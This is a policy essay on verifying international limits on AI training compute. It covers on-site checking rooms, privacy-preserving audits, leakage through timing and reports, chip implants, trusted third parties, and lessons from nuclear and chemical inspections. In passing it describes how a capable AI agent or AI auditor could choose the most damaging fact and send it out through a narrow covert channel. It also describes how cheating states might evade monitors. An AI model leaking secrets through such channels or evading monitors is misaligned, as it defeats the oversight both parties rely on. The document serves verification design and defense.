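Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants a system that states could add to existing chips within weeks or months of deciding to do so. It should cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Recorders collect hashes as before, but the checks run inside the inspected state's own data center, so confidential data never leaves the site, even in encrypted form.

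Cankaya doubts that rival states could agree on a single trusted computer. Nuclear researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. The checking room would therefore contain at least three separate systems, one trusted by each state and one by a third party. Every system would receive the same records and rerun the same work, and a result could leave the room only if all their outputs matched.

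Each system would pair a fast commercial AI chip with a very simple computer that its owner trusts. The simple computer would give the AI chip the inputs but not the operator's claimed answer, so a compromised chip could not fake a match.

Cankaya also suggests a way to check for hidden work inside a cluster. Inspectors would fill all of its memory with random data, then demand randomly chosen pieces within a strict time limit. If the cluster answered correctly and in time, it would have had no room to keep a secret model. Refilling the fast memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and refilling their disks would take hours.

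Keeping the data on site avoids the risk of moving model weights to a foreign or shared building. But it requires secure checking rooms in every monitored data center, any of which could fail. Cankaya acknowledges this and leaves open whether a few shared sites would be better. The design is a working draft, and Cankaya has asked security experts to find its mistakes.

The nuclear record suggests some caution about the prediction that development will take only a few years. Glaser, Barak and Goldston published their first paper on the idea in 2012, and 14 years later warhead researchers are still demonstrating parts of the method in laboratories. *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* notes that, despite decades of research, nobody has fully worked out the best procedure. But no government urgently needed those systems, because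 governments could verify treaty limits on deployed warheads by checking the missiles, submarines and bombers that carried them. AI companies also have strong commercial reasons to improve some of the components, including protected chips and exact reruns. The recorders and the neutral data center have no comparable market, so governments would probably have to pay for them before they had an agreement to verify.

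## Finding what privacy-preserving checks still leak

If governments paid for the recorders and the neutral data center, each would want to know what else the equipment might reveal to its rival. Coe and Vaynman's result that a deal is always possible holds only when nothing leaks, but every real scheme is likely to leak something.

Daley proposes a requirement he calls filterability. Monitors must be able to separate the answer about compliance from everything else they touch, and the inspected state must be able to check what they collected, kept and passed on. A promise by inspectors to ignore what they saw would not be enough. The requirement extends Vaynman's idea that states need demonstrable control over the information monitors collect. Daley admits it is still conjecture whether anyone can meet the requirement at AI data centers against a hostile state.

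### How to audit a scheme for leaks

An audit begins by defining the adversary. Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which the rival government and all its companies work together to steal model weights, code and training data. They have some of the best hackers in the world, and they can build a copy of the monitoring system and practice attacking it in secret.

The auditors then list everything this adversary could observe, including things nobody meant to report. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for proving that a commercial AI service computed its answers correctly, has such a list, which includes the number of tokens the model used, the timing of its answers, changes of model, and declared outages. AI companies already tell customers some of this, such as how many tokens a model used for hidden reasoning.

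The design withholds a running count of requests. If answers carried serial numbers, a rival could send one request today and another tomorrow, then subtract the two numbers to learn how many requests the service had handled in between. The proofs also come in fixed-size containers, so their length reveals nothing.

The claim being proved can also leak information. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026) warns that a public claim can identify the secret no matter how good the cryptography is. A proof that a training run used exactly 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP discloses the run's size, while a proof that it used less than 10²⁶ FLOP discloses much less.

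Auditors also have to consider what the outputs reveal over time and in combination with other intelligence. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 10% chance that a state is preparing a secret crash program. Satellite images show a data center giving off more heat, which is four times as likely if the suspicion is true as if it is false, and job advertisements show its operator hiring, which is twice as likely. If the clues are independent, the chance rises to 47%. The operator then asks to postpone a check, which is three times as likely if the suspicion is true, and the chance rises to 73%. The postponement alone would have raised it from 10% to only 25%.

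These numbers are invented, but they suggest a way to measure a leak. Auditors can compare what the rival would conclude with and without the scheme's outputs. They can't do much about the satellite images or job advertisements, and Daley points out that no safeguard in an agreement can control what intelligence agencies infer from other sources.

Showing that a scheme leaks is easier than showing that it doesn't. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) separates two tasks for AI models: finding one prompt that makes a model disclose a secret, and certifying that the chance of disclosure stays below a limit for every permitted prompt. A limited search can miss prompts that leak, so when an audit of a treaty scheme finds no leaks, the strength of that evidence depends on how thorough the search was.

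Daley cites recent work on minimal disclosure in which researchers measured and reduced leakage in six bounded verification tasks. Daley doesn't think this work establishes filterability for a whole agreement facing a hostile state, and the example above suggests why. A bounded task has a fixed set of outputs, but a state can combine the outputs of many checks with its own intelligence, keep them for years, and tamper with the equipment that produces them.

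### Reports, delays and investigations

Truthful reports can together reveal a lot. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) concludes this about AI systems that question each other under supervision, including through what they reveal by breaking off an exchange. The same applies to inspections, where a state that refuses one randomly chosen check shows its rival which week's work was sensitive.

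States could set fixed reporting dates and make every report the same length. They would also need a rule for late reports, because a delay reveals information too. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* suggests limiting access to the records, shortening exchanges or reporting less precisely, but each could make the checks less reliable.

Routine technical data can be surprisingly revealing. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes software that distinguishes training from other work with 98.2% accuracy by reading the counters already built into AI chips once a second. This would be very useful to inspectors, but a site with 100,000 chips would produce at least 8.6 billion readings a day, and a rival that received them all could later search them for other information.

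To keep the data from the inspecting state, the software could instead run inside the data center and pass on a single answer. The inspecting state would then have to trust the counters, the connection and the software, since an operator who controls the machines could forge the readings.

Failed checks may expose more than successful ones, because the operator may have to disclose more during the investigation that follows. Cankaya wants the states to agree in advance on how much more the operator must disclose at each stage. With the 27% chance of a false alarm from the earlier example, about 14 of the 52 weekly audits in a year would raise one. A hostile state could cause more false alarms by making its own computer in the checking room report a mismatch. A review of the scheme's leaks that covered only routine reports could therefore miss most of what the scheme would disclose in practice.

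### Equipment from the other side

UNSCOM's cameras in Iraq reportedly had hidden antennas, a warning that a visitor's equipment can have hidden functions. A recorder in a data center would be much closer to the secrets, and examining its chips would not be enough to rule out an implant. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of methods for verifying chips during design and manufacture, which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. An attacker could hide a malicious circuit in a component that the chip's designer bought from another company, or substitute a piece of silicon inside the finished package, and a software update would not fix either problem.

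Cankaya therefore treats every chip as untrusted, even after inspection, unless the state relying on it made it at home. The host checks its own copy of every outgoing hash and releases the hashes at its own pace so that their timing can't carry a message. Spyware in a recorder would still need a way to get the stolen data out, such as an unnoticed radio signal or a corrupt guard. To reduce the risk of a corrupt guard, the host could insist that inspection teams include people of different backgrounds who watch one another.

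Simpler devices, such as sensors that measure power use, are another option. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, notes that these sensors give only a coarse picture of what a data center is doing. That limits what can leak, but it also makes cheating harder to spot. Engineers could publish the sensors' designs to help a host confirm that the devices can't send more data than they should.

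None of this would stop every leak. Cankaya and colleagues think it is probably futile to try to block even single bits from leaving a data center, so a host has to consider how much harm a very slow leak could do. The table assumes a leak of one bit per second.

| Secret | Assumed size | Time to leak |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a large model | 1 terabyte | about 250,000 years |
| Training code | 10 megabytes | 2.5 years |
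| The idea behind a new method | a sentence of 100 characters | 13 minutes |
| Whether a military project has begun | 1 bit | 1 second |

A limit on the rate of leakage protects model weights very well but military plans hardly at all. In 1973, the computer scientist Butler Lampson pointed out that a program handling a customer's confidential data could hide some of it in the amount of the bill it sends to its owner. Engineers usually respond by making such channels as narrow as they can. In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) makes the general argument that less leakage need not mean less harm, because a capable AI agent could work out which single fact would do the most damage and use the whole channel to send it.

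Unlike a power meter, an AI model used as an auditor might select which information to leak. The AViD participants discussed having AI models analyze confidential data and share only overall results. This would let monitors check far more records, but it would also expose the host's secrets to a system able to identify the most valuable one. If the model or the software around it came from the rival, the host would have good reason to refuse it and prefer a slower program simple enough for its own experts to read.

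### Tests that need an outside judge

A computer can count the operations in a training run, but checking a cap on capability requires human judgment or an experiment to determine whether a model's answers would help someone make a weapon. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) prove in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that checks relying on such judgments or experiments cannot in general be zero-knowledge, even if the checker may take much longer than the original computation.

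One example from Chiesa and colleagues is a company that wants to show a partner that a secret drug molecule passes a laboratory test. To run the test itself, the partner would need a sample, from which it could work out the structure. Chiesa and colleagues show that if a laboratory signs its results, the company can prove that a genuine result supports its claim without showing the partner the molecule. But the laboratory still sees the molecule, and both sides have to trust it to sign only true results. To check a cap on AI capability this way, the United States and China would need a judge whom both trusted with the answers of their strongest models. The theorem rules out a method that works for every such check, so some particular tests may still be possible in private.

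Inspectors also have secrets to protect, including their test questions. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) of Google DeepMind compare a model whose developer has seen the test questions to a student who has peeked at an exam. Questions about weapons could also contain classified information or reveal what the inspecting state knows and fears.

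MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot that kept both the questions and the model confidential. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unused questions from an existing set of safety tests. The two parties first approved the code. The encrypted questions and model weights then entered Google's protected computing area, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the results. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate evaluation with its own private questions.

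This is good evidence that a developer and a friendly evaluator can keep secrets from each other, but rival states would need much stronger protection. The protected area was Google's, and according to AViD's summary, such areas usually offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks and are rarely practical for the largest models. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, considers it unclear whether the security assumptions behind these areas are acceptable for this purpose. Given these security concerns, an American intelligence agency is unlikely to load classified questions onto chips in a Chinese data center.

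### Records sealed today and read later

A rival may learn more from stored reports once it has better AI, as Daley warned. An agreement could require the rival to delete old reports, but nobody could confirm that an intelligence agency had kept no copies. A rival may also store encrypted data in the hope of decrypting it later. How serious this is depends on the kind of protection used.

Encrypted records that leave the site are the most exposed. A rival could copy them on the way to the neutral data center. A large enough quantum computer would break the older methods of exchanging encryption keys, which rely on factoring large numbers or on related problems. Many of the newer methods rely instead on problems about lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, and mathematicians may find better attacks on those. Moving to a stronger method afterwards would not protect records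 the rival has already copied. Cankaya's design avoids this problem by keeping the records on site.

Hash-based commitments should last longer because they don't depend on factoring or lattices. If the operator mixes a random 256-bit number into each one, a rival trying to guess the contents faces up to 2²⁵⁶ possibilities. The best known quantum method would cut the work to about 2¹²⁸ steps, which is still too many to be practical. The weak point is the random number, which an implant could make predictable.

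The Pedersen commitments used to add up sealed totals hide their contents permanently because, as in the earlier toy example, the same seal fits any quantity. However, an operator with a quantum computer could open an old seal to show a false number. Similarly, someone who could break the digital signatures could forge a report. Both failures would make cheating harder to detect, but they wouldn't expose old secrets. Chiesa and colleagues' proof system needs only secure hash functions, so it doesn't depend on lattices either.

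The operator's archive of original records, kept for later checks, may be a bigger danger than any of these. A spy who got into it would find a year or more of a company's work in one place, already organized. A shorter period for challenges would reduce this risk but give inspectors less time to follow up on a late tip.

How long the protection must last depends on the secret. Model weights and training methods go out of date quickly, so encryption that holds for ten years is more than enough for both. But the location of an underground military site needs protection for as long as the site is in use.

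### Commercial and military compute

For commercial chips, the remaining leaks seem tolerable if the records stay on site, the reports follow a fixed schedule and the host controls everything the monitoring equipment sends. China would reveal more than the United States, where much of this information is already public. Training methods are the main exception because even a short message can reveal a valuable idea, though an engineer who changes jobs can also reveal it. This judgment depends on equipment that engineers have yet to build at full scale and test against skilled attackers.

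For military compute, the tradeoff remains severe. A single bit can reveal that a project has begun, and a rival can combine it with satellite images and intercepted messages. The secrets last for decades, and every false alarm would lead to questions the armed forces don't want to answer. Better cryptography would help little, because much of the information comes from the existence and timing of the checks.

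Armed forces could reduce the exposure by doing their large training runs at commercial sites. A military run would then be one of thousands of sealed jobs, all covered by the site's single pass-or-fail result. But random checks would sometimes select part of the military run. In Cankaya's checking room, every state's computer receives the same records, so the military would have to let a rival's machine process them and rely on guards and simple circuits to keep it from leaking them.

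## Deciding who receives the data and how much doubt to accept

Even if engineers reduce leaks as far as they can, a monitoring scheme has to report to someone. The data could go directly to the rival government, to a joint body set up by the two governments, or to an international agency. The governments could also rely on a machine that releases only a verdict. Whichever they choose, some doubt about compliance will remain, and each government will have to decide how much to accept.

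### What a trusted third party would change

Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could in principle avoid the transparency–security tradeoff. The inspected state would give the third party all the access it needed, and the third party would tell the rival only whether that state was complying. But they worry that the third party may be biased and not report cheating it finds, or that the rival may infiltrate it, as the United States reportedly did with UNSCOM in Iraq.

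The earlier worked example gives a rough idea of how discreet and honest an agency would have to be. In that example, no deal was possible if direct inspection leaked at a severity of s = 3. To bring s down to 1.8, where a deal is just possible, an agency could let through no more than about 60% of those leaks. If it let through a third, s would be 1, but the agency would also have to report at least 56% of the violations that its inspectors found and the rival's own intelligence missed. If it reported fewer, inspectors would have to look more closely to make up the difference, which would leak more than the inspected state could accept.

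| Recipient | What the rival gets if all goes well | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rival government | Everything the monitors collect | It uses the information in a race or a war |
| Joint body | Whatever the two states agree to share | Staff report secrets home, or one state blocks a finding |
| International agency | A judgment about compliance | It hides violations, or spies get in |
| Machine | A pass or a fail | Someone rigs it, or nobody can explain a fail |

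Harack and colleagues suggest combining software with human assessors, who could enter the mutually trusted data center when the software can't settle a dispute. For each judgment, an assessor would send out a single bit indicating whether the party had complied. Because assessors would remember what they saw, they might have to accept a ban of several years on working for any state or leading AI company. In extreme cases they might have to live in a sealed-off location for years, which Harack and colleagues think would be unworkable in most situations.

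Another option is for each state's regulator to check that state's companies, without foreign inspectors. An international organization would then check whether the regulator applied the agreed rules, much as in civil aviation. Harack and colleagues expect inspected states to prefer this, but they expect inspecting states to want to look for themselves. It would probably not be enough between the United States and China, because a regulator that answers to a government can't do much to reassure people who suspect that government.

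### A body that withholds nothing from Washington or Beijing

A November 2025 draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would send monitoring data to a joint body, the Coalition Technical Body. An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would appoint its head, and either country could veto the body's decisions. The body would coordinate the monitoring and pass everything it received or produced to both governments, unfiltered.

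Every 90 days, each member would have to give the body an updated register of all its clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents, listing locations, serial numbers and the connections between chips. Before any training run above 10²² FLOP, a threshold that a university or a bank could reach, the body's staff would get supervised access to all the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing. They could not take data or storage devices away, but the body could ask for checkpoints, including the finished model. Read literally, the draft would then require the body to send those checkpoints to Washington and Beijing.

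This arrangement largely removes the worry about partiality. The body could not hide evidence, and each government's analysts could compare the raw data with their own intelligence instead of relying on someone else's conclusions. The draft predicts that both countries will insist on being able to do this. But the arrangement also removes the secrecy that a third party was supposed to provide, because each government would receive all the data without having to plant spies in the body.

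This treaty may expose fewer secrets than it seems to. It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and the runs it monitored could use only techniques from an approved list, so inspectors would see few new methods. Sensitive sites could have more automated monitoring and fewer visits from foreign inspectors. The proposal acknowledges that verification may leak sensitive information, but accepts this on the grounds that a race to superintelligence is far more dangerous. Similarly, in the earlier example, a small chance of ruin for both sides made much larger leaks tolerable. A government less worried about ruin might reject the same terms. If a looser cap let frontier training continue, a body like this would reveal each country's best methods to the other.

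The draft also requires inspectors who visit a suspected site to pass on only what is relevant to the treaty. That is hard to reconcile with unfiltered sharing unless the data is filtered before it reaches the body, so most of the protection would depend on the equipment and rules at each site.

The whole Executive Council would have to agree to any visit to a suspected site, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, but the other country would have no way to inspect the site. Other members, such as France or India, would be worse off because they would hand over their registers to a body that withheld nothing from the two superpowers, but would have no right to see the superpowers' own registers.

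### How chemical and nuclear inspectors protect secrets

The Chemical Weapons Convention relies on managed access, which lets the inspected state limit what inspectors see as long as it addresses their suspicion in some other way. For inspections of suspected sites, the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site) allows the host to remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals are present. The host may also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings to enter instead of entering them all.

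In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the suspicion. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. No inspector may come from the host country or the country that asked for the inspection, and the team may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant. The convention's annex on protecting confidential information is as legally binding as its main articles, according to the same site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*.

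Several of these rules would suit AI. Inspectors could choose which jobs to check, and software could report only whether a run was over the limit, much as the chemical analysis shows only whether a banned substance is present. But a host can't log off the computers that inspectors have come to examine. Barring American and Chinese inspectors from each other's sites would also exclude many of the people who know most about frontier training.

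Timing is a bigger problem. A host can keep a chemical inspection team waiting for up to 108 hours after it arrives in the country. Meanwhile, the team can monitor traffic leaving the site and inspect some vehicles, which makes it harder to remove weapons or equipment. But a terabyte of model weights could leave a data center in 80 seconds over a 100-gigabit link. The draft treaty on superintelligence shortens the wait to 24 hours, which is far too long unless monitors have already installed recorders on the cables. Managed access is also unproven in the hardest cases, because none of these inspections has ever taken place.

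The International Atomic Energy Agency has much more practice at protecting secrets. Its standard safeguards agreement commits it to "take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets". Its staff have a duty of confidentiality and face criminal penalties for leaks. Governments give the agency intelligence, including satellite images, but they can't expect to receive another country's industrial secrets in return. The draft quotes the agency's commitment, but its own technical body couldn't keep secrets from the US or Chinese government.

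Even these protections have not given inspectors access to every site. Coe and Vaynman point to the nuclear deal with Iran, which provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. International inspectors at those bases might have helped the United States gather information for an attack. Critics called the monitoring inadequate, but Coe and Vaynman reply that Iran might have refused a deal with perfect transparency, and that imperfect transparency may be enough.

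### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Scientists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake using seismographs, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors to examine suspicious events. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven.

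Both sides had changed their positions several times. In 1960 the United States suggested 20 inspections and the Soviet Union three, according to Time. In November 1961 the Soviet Union withdrew its offer, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". The US State Department's *171. Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* recounts that in October 1962 a Soviet deputy foreign minister asked whether the Americans could accept two or three inspections by invitation.

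Daley argues that three and seven were both political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not scientific results. The US State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* notes that American officials also disagreed among themselves.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why science could not settle how many inspections were enough. Suppose one of 20 suspicious events a year is a secret test. Inspectors have a 15% chance of finding it if they examine three events at random, and a 35% chance if they examine seven. If a country needs five tests to develop a useful weapon, the chance of catching at least one rises to 60% with three inspections and 92% with seven. Someone who thinks a single test would be dangerous may find even seven inspections too few, while someone who thinks a cheater would need five tests may be satisfied with three inspections.

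Some of the reasons for demanding stricter verification had little to do with detecting tests. Western governments feared that a weakly verified ban would set a bad precedent for later agreements, according to ADST (2016), an American organization that collects diplomats' recollections. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) lists domestic pressure, the wish to win over public opinion, and technical uncertainty about verification among the difficulties in earlier test-ban talks.

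On July 15, 1963, Khrushchev told the American and British negotiators that he would allow no inspections. The US State Department's *338. Editorial Note* records that they proposed banning tests in three environments without inspection. On August 5, the three governments signed a treaty that left out underground tests, which would have required inspectors. Both sides had accepted some doubt in principle, but they could not agree on how much.

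The same choice would arise with AI. Harack and colleagues imagine a system that monitors 80% of a state's computing hardware perfectly and the rest not at all, and say there is no short answer to how worried a rival state should be. At the rate used earlier, the unmonitored fifth would need about 145 days for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP if the state has a million H100-equivalents in total, and about 15 days if it has ten million. Governments, not engineers, have to decide whether those times are long enough.

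### How doubt becomes a demand for more access

Opponents of a treaty can use real doubts to argue against it. Daley draws on Gallagher's history of the test-ban debates, in which cavity decoupling was a prominent example. Setting off a bomb in a large enough underground cavity weakens the seismic signal. The physics was sound, but a cheater would also have had to find suitable rock, dig the cavity, contain the explosion and avoid leaving other evidence. Opponents assumed that all this would be easy and argued that any remaining chance of cheating ruled out a treaty. Supporters stressed the difficulty of cheating and the consequences of getting caught.

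An AI cap would invite similar arguments. Someone could truthfully object that no monitoring system can find every hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s. That objection is weak against a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, which such a cluster would need decades to exceed, but serious against a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, which it could exceed in about a month. Daley expects some objections to reveal real defects and others to be engineering requirements meant to kill the agreement.

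He also describes a feedback loop in which a state that fears spying restricts what monitors can see, which leaves its rival less sure that the state is complying. Politicians, military officials and agencies in the rival country use that doubt to demand stricter verification. This requires more access, which makes the first state more afraid of spying. Better analysis software and new training methods can speed up the loop.

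Whether the loop escalates depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose one state withdraws ten units of access, and each later reaction is half as large as the one before. The reactions shrink toward zero and the total withdrawal approaches 20 units, so a deal may still be possible. If each reaction is larger than the one before, the talks eventually fail.

The historical evidence is mixed. In the test-ban talks, American demands fell from 20 inspections to seven, when the loop predicts they would rise, but the two sides still failed to agree. In the INF negotiations, American officials dropped their demand for "anytime, anywhere" inspections once they considered what Soviet inspectors could see in the United States. Mutual access can therefore weaken the loop, because a government that demands more access has to allow more at home. This would work less well for an AI cap if the two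 countries had very different secrets to protect.

### Testing the monitoring before negotiating

Daley wants governments to test monitoring systems together before they settle on negotiating positions. His precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas later used in the verification system for the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. An AI version would have to work much faster, with short rounds of testing that participants could revise as the technology changed. It could begin with unofficial exercises or separate ones in each country. AI laboratories, chip makers, cloud companies and intelligence agencies would check what each system detected, what it leaked and how quickly it gave warning.

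Engineers could limit the secrets exposed in early trials by using a purpose-built site and a model whose weights were already public. The trials would also give both countries experience with the equipment before anyone depended on it. But technical agreement doesn't guarantee that a treaty will be ratified. The US Senate rejected the nuclear test-ban treaty in 1999, after opponents again argued that small explosions could escape detection.

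He also proposes testing whether doubts about the monitoring are justified. The parties would agree on the ways a cheater might try to defeat it, then have experts attempt them. The experts would disclose who funded them, other teams would repeat the tests, and the results would include a margin of uncertainty. To avoid showing cheaters how to evade the monitoring, a panel that both states trusted could keep the methods secret and publish only its conclusions.

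Such tests could narrow a dispute but would seldom end it. If monitors caught nine of ten simulated violations, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. Opponents of a deal would cite the low end and supporters the high end. If monitors caught 90 of 100, the range would shrink to about 82–95%, but large trials with real hardware would be expensive. The results would also apply only to the tricks the experts tried, and neither government would reveal everything its satellites and spies could detect.

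The panel would face the same problem as any other third party, since each state would have to trust it with secrets and believe its conclusions. Daley acknowledges this and expects his proposals to slow the feedback loop rather than break it. They would probably work better if each government stated, before seeing any results, the detection rate it required. Opponents could still raise the standard afterwards, but they would have to explain why the old one was no longer enough.
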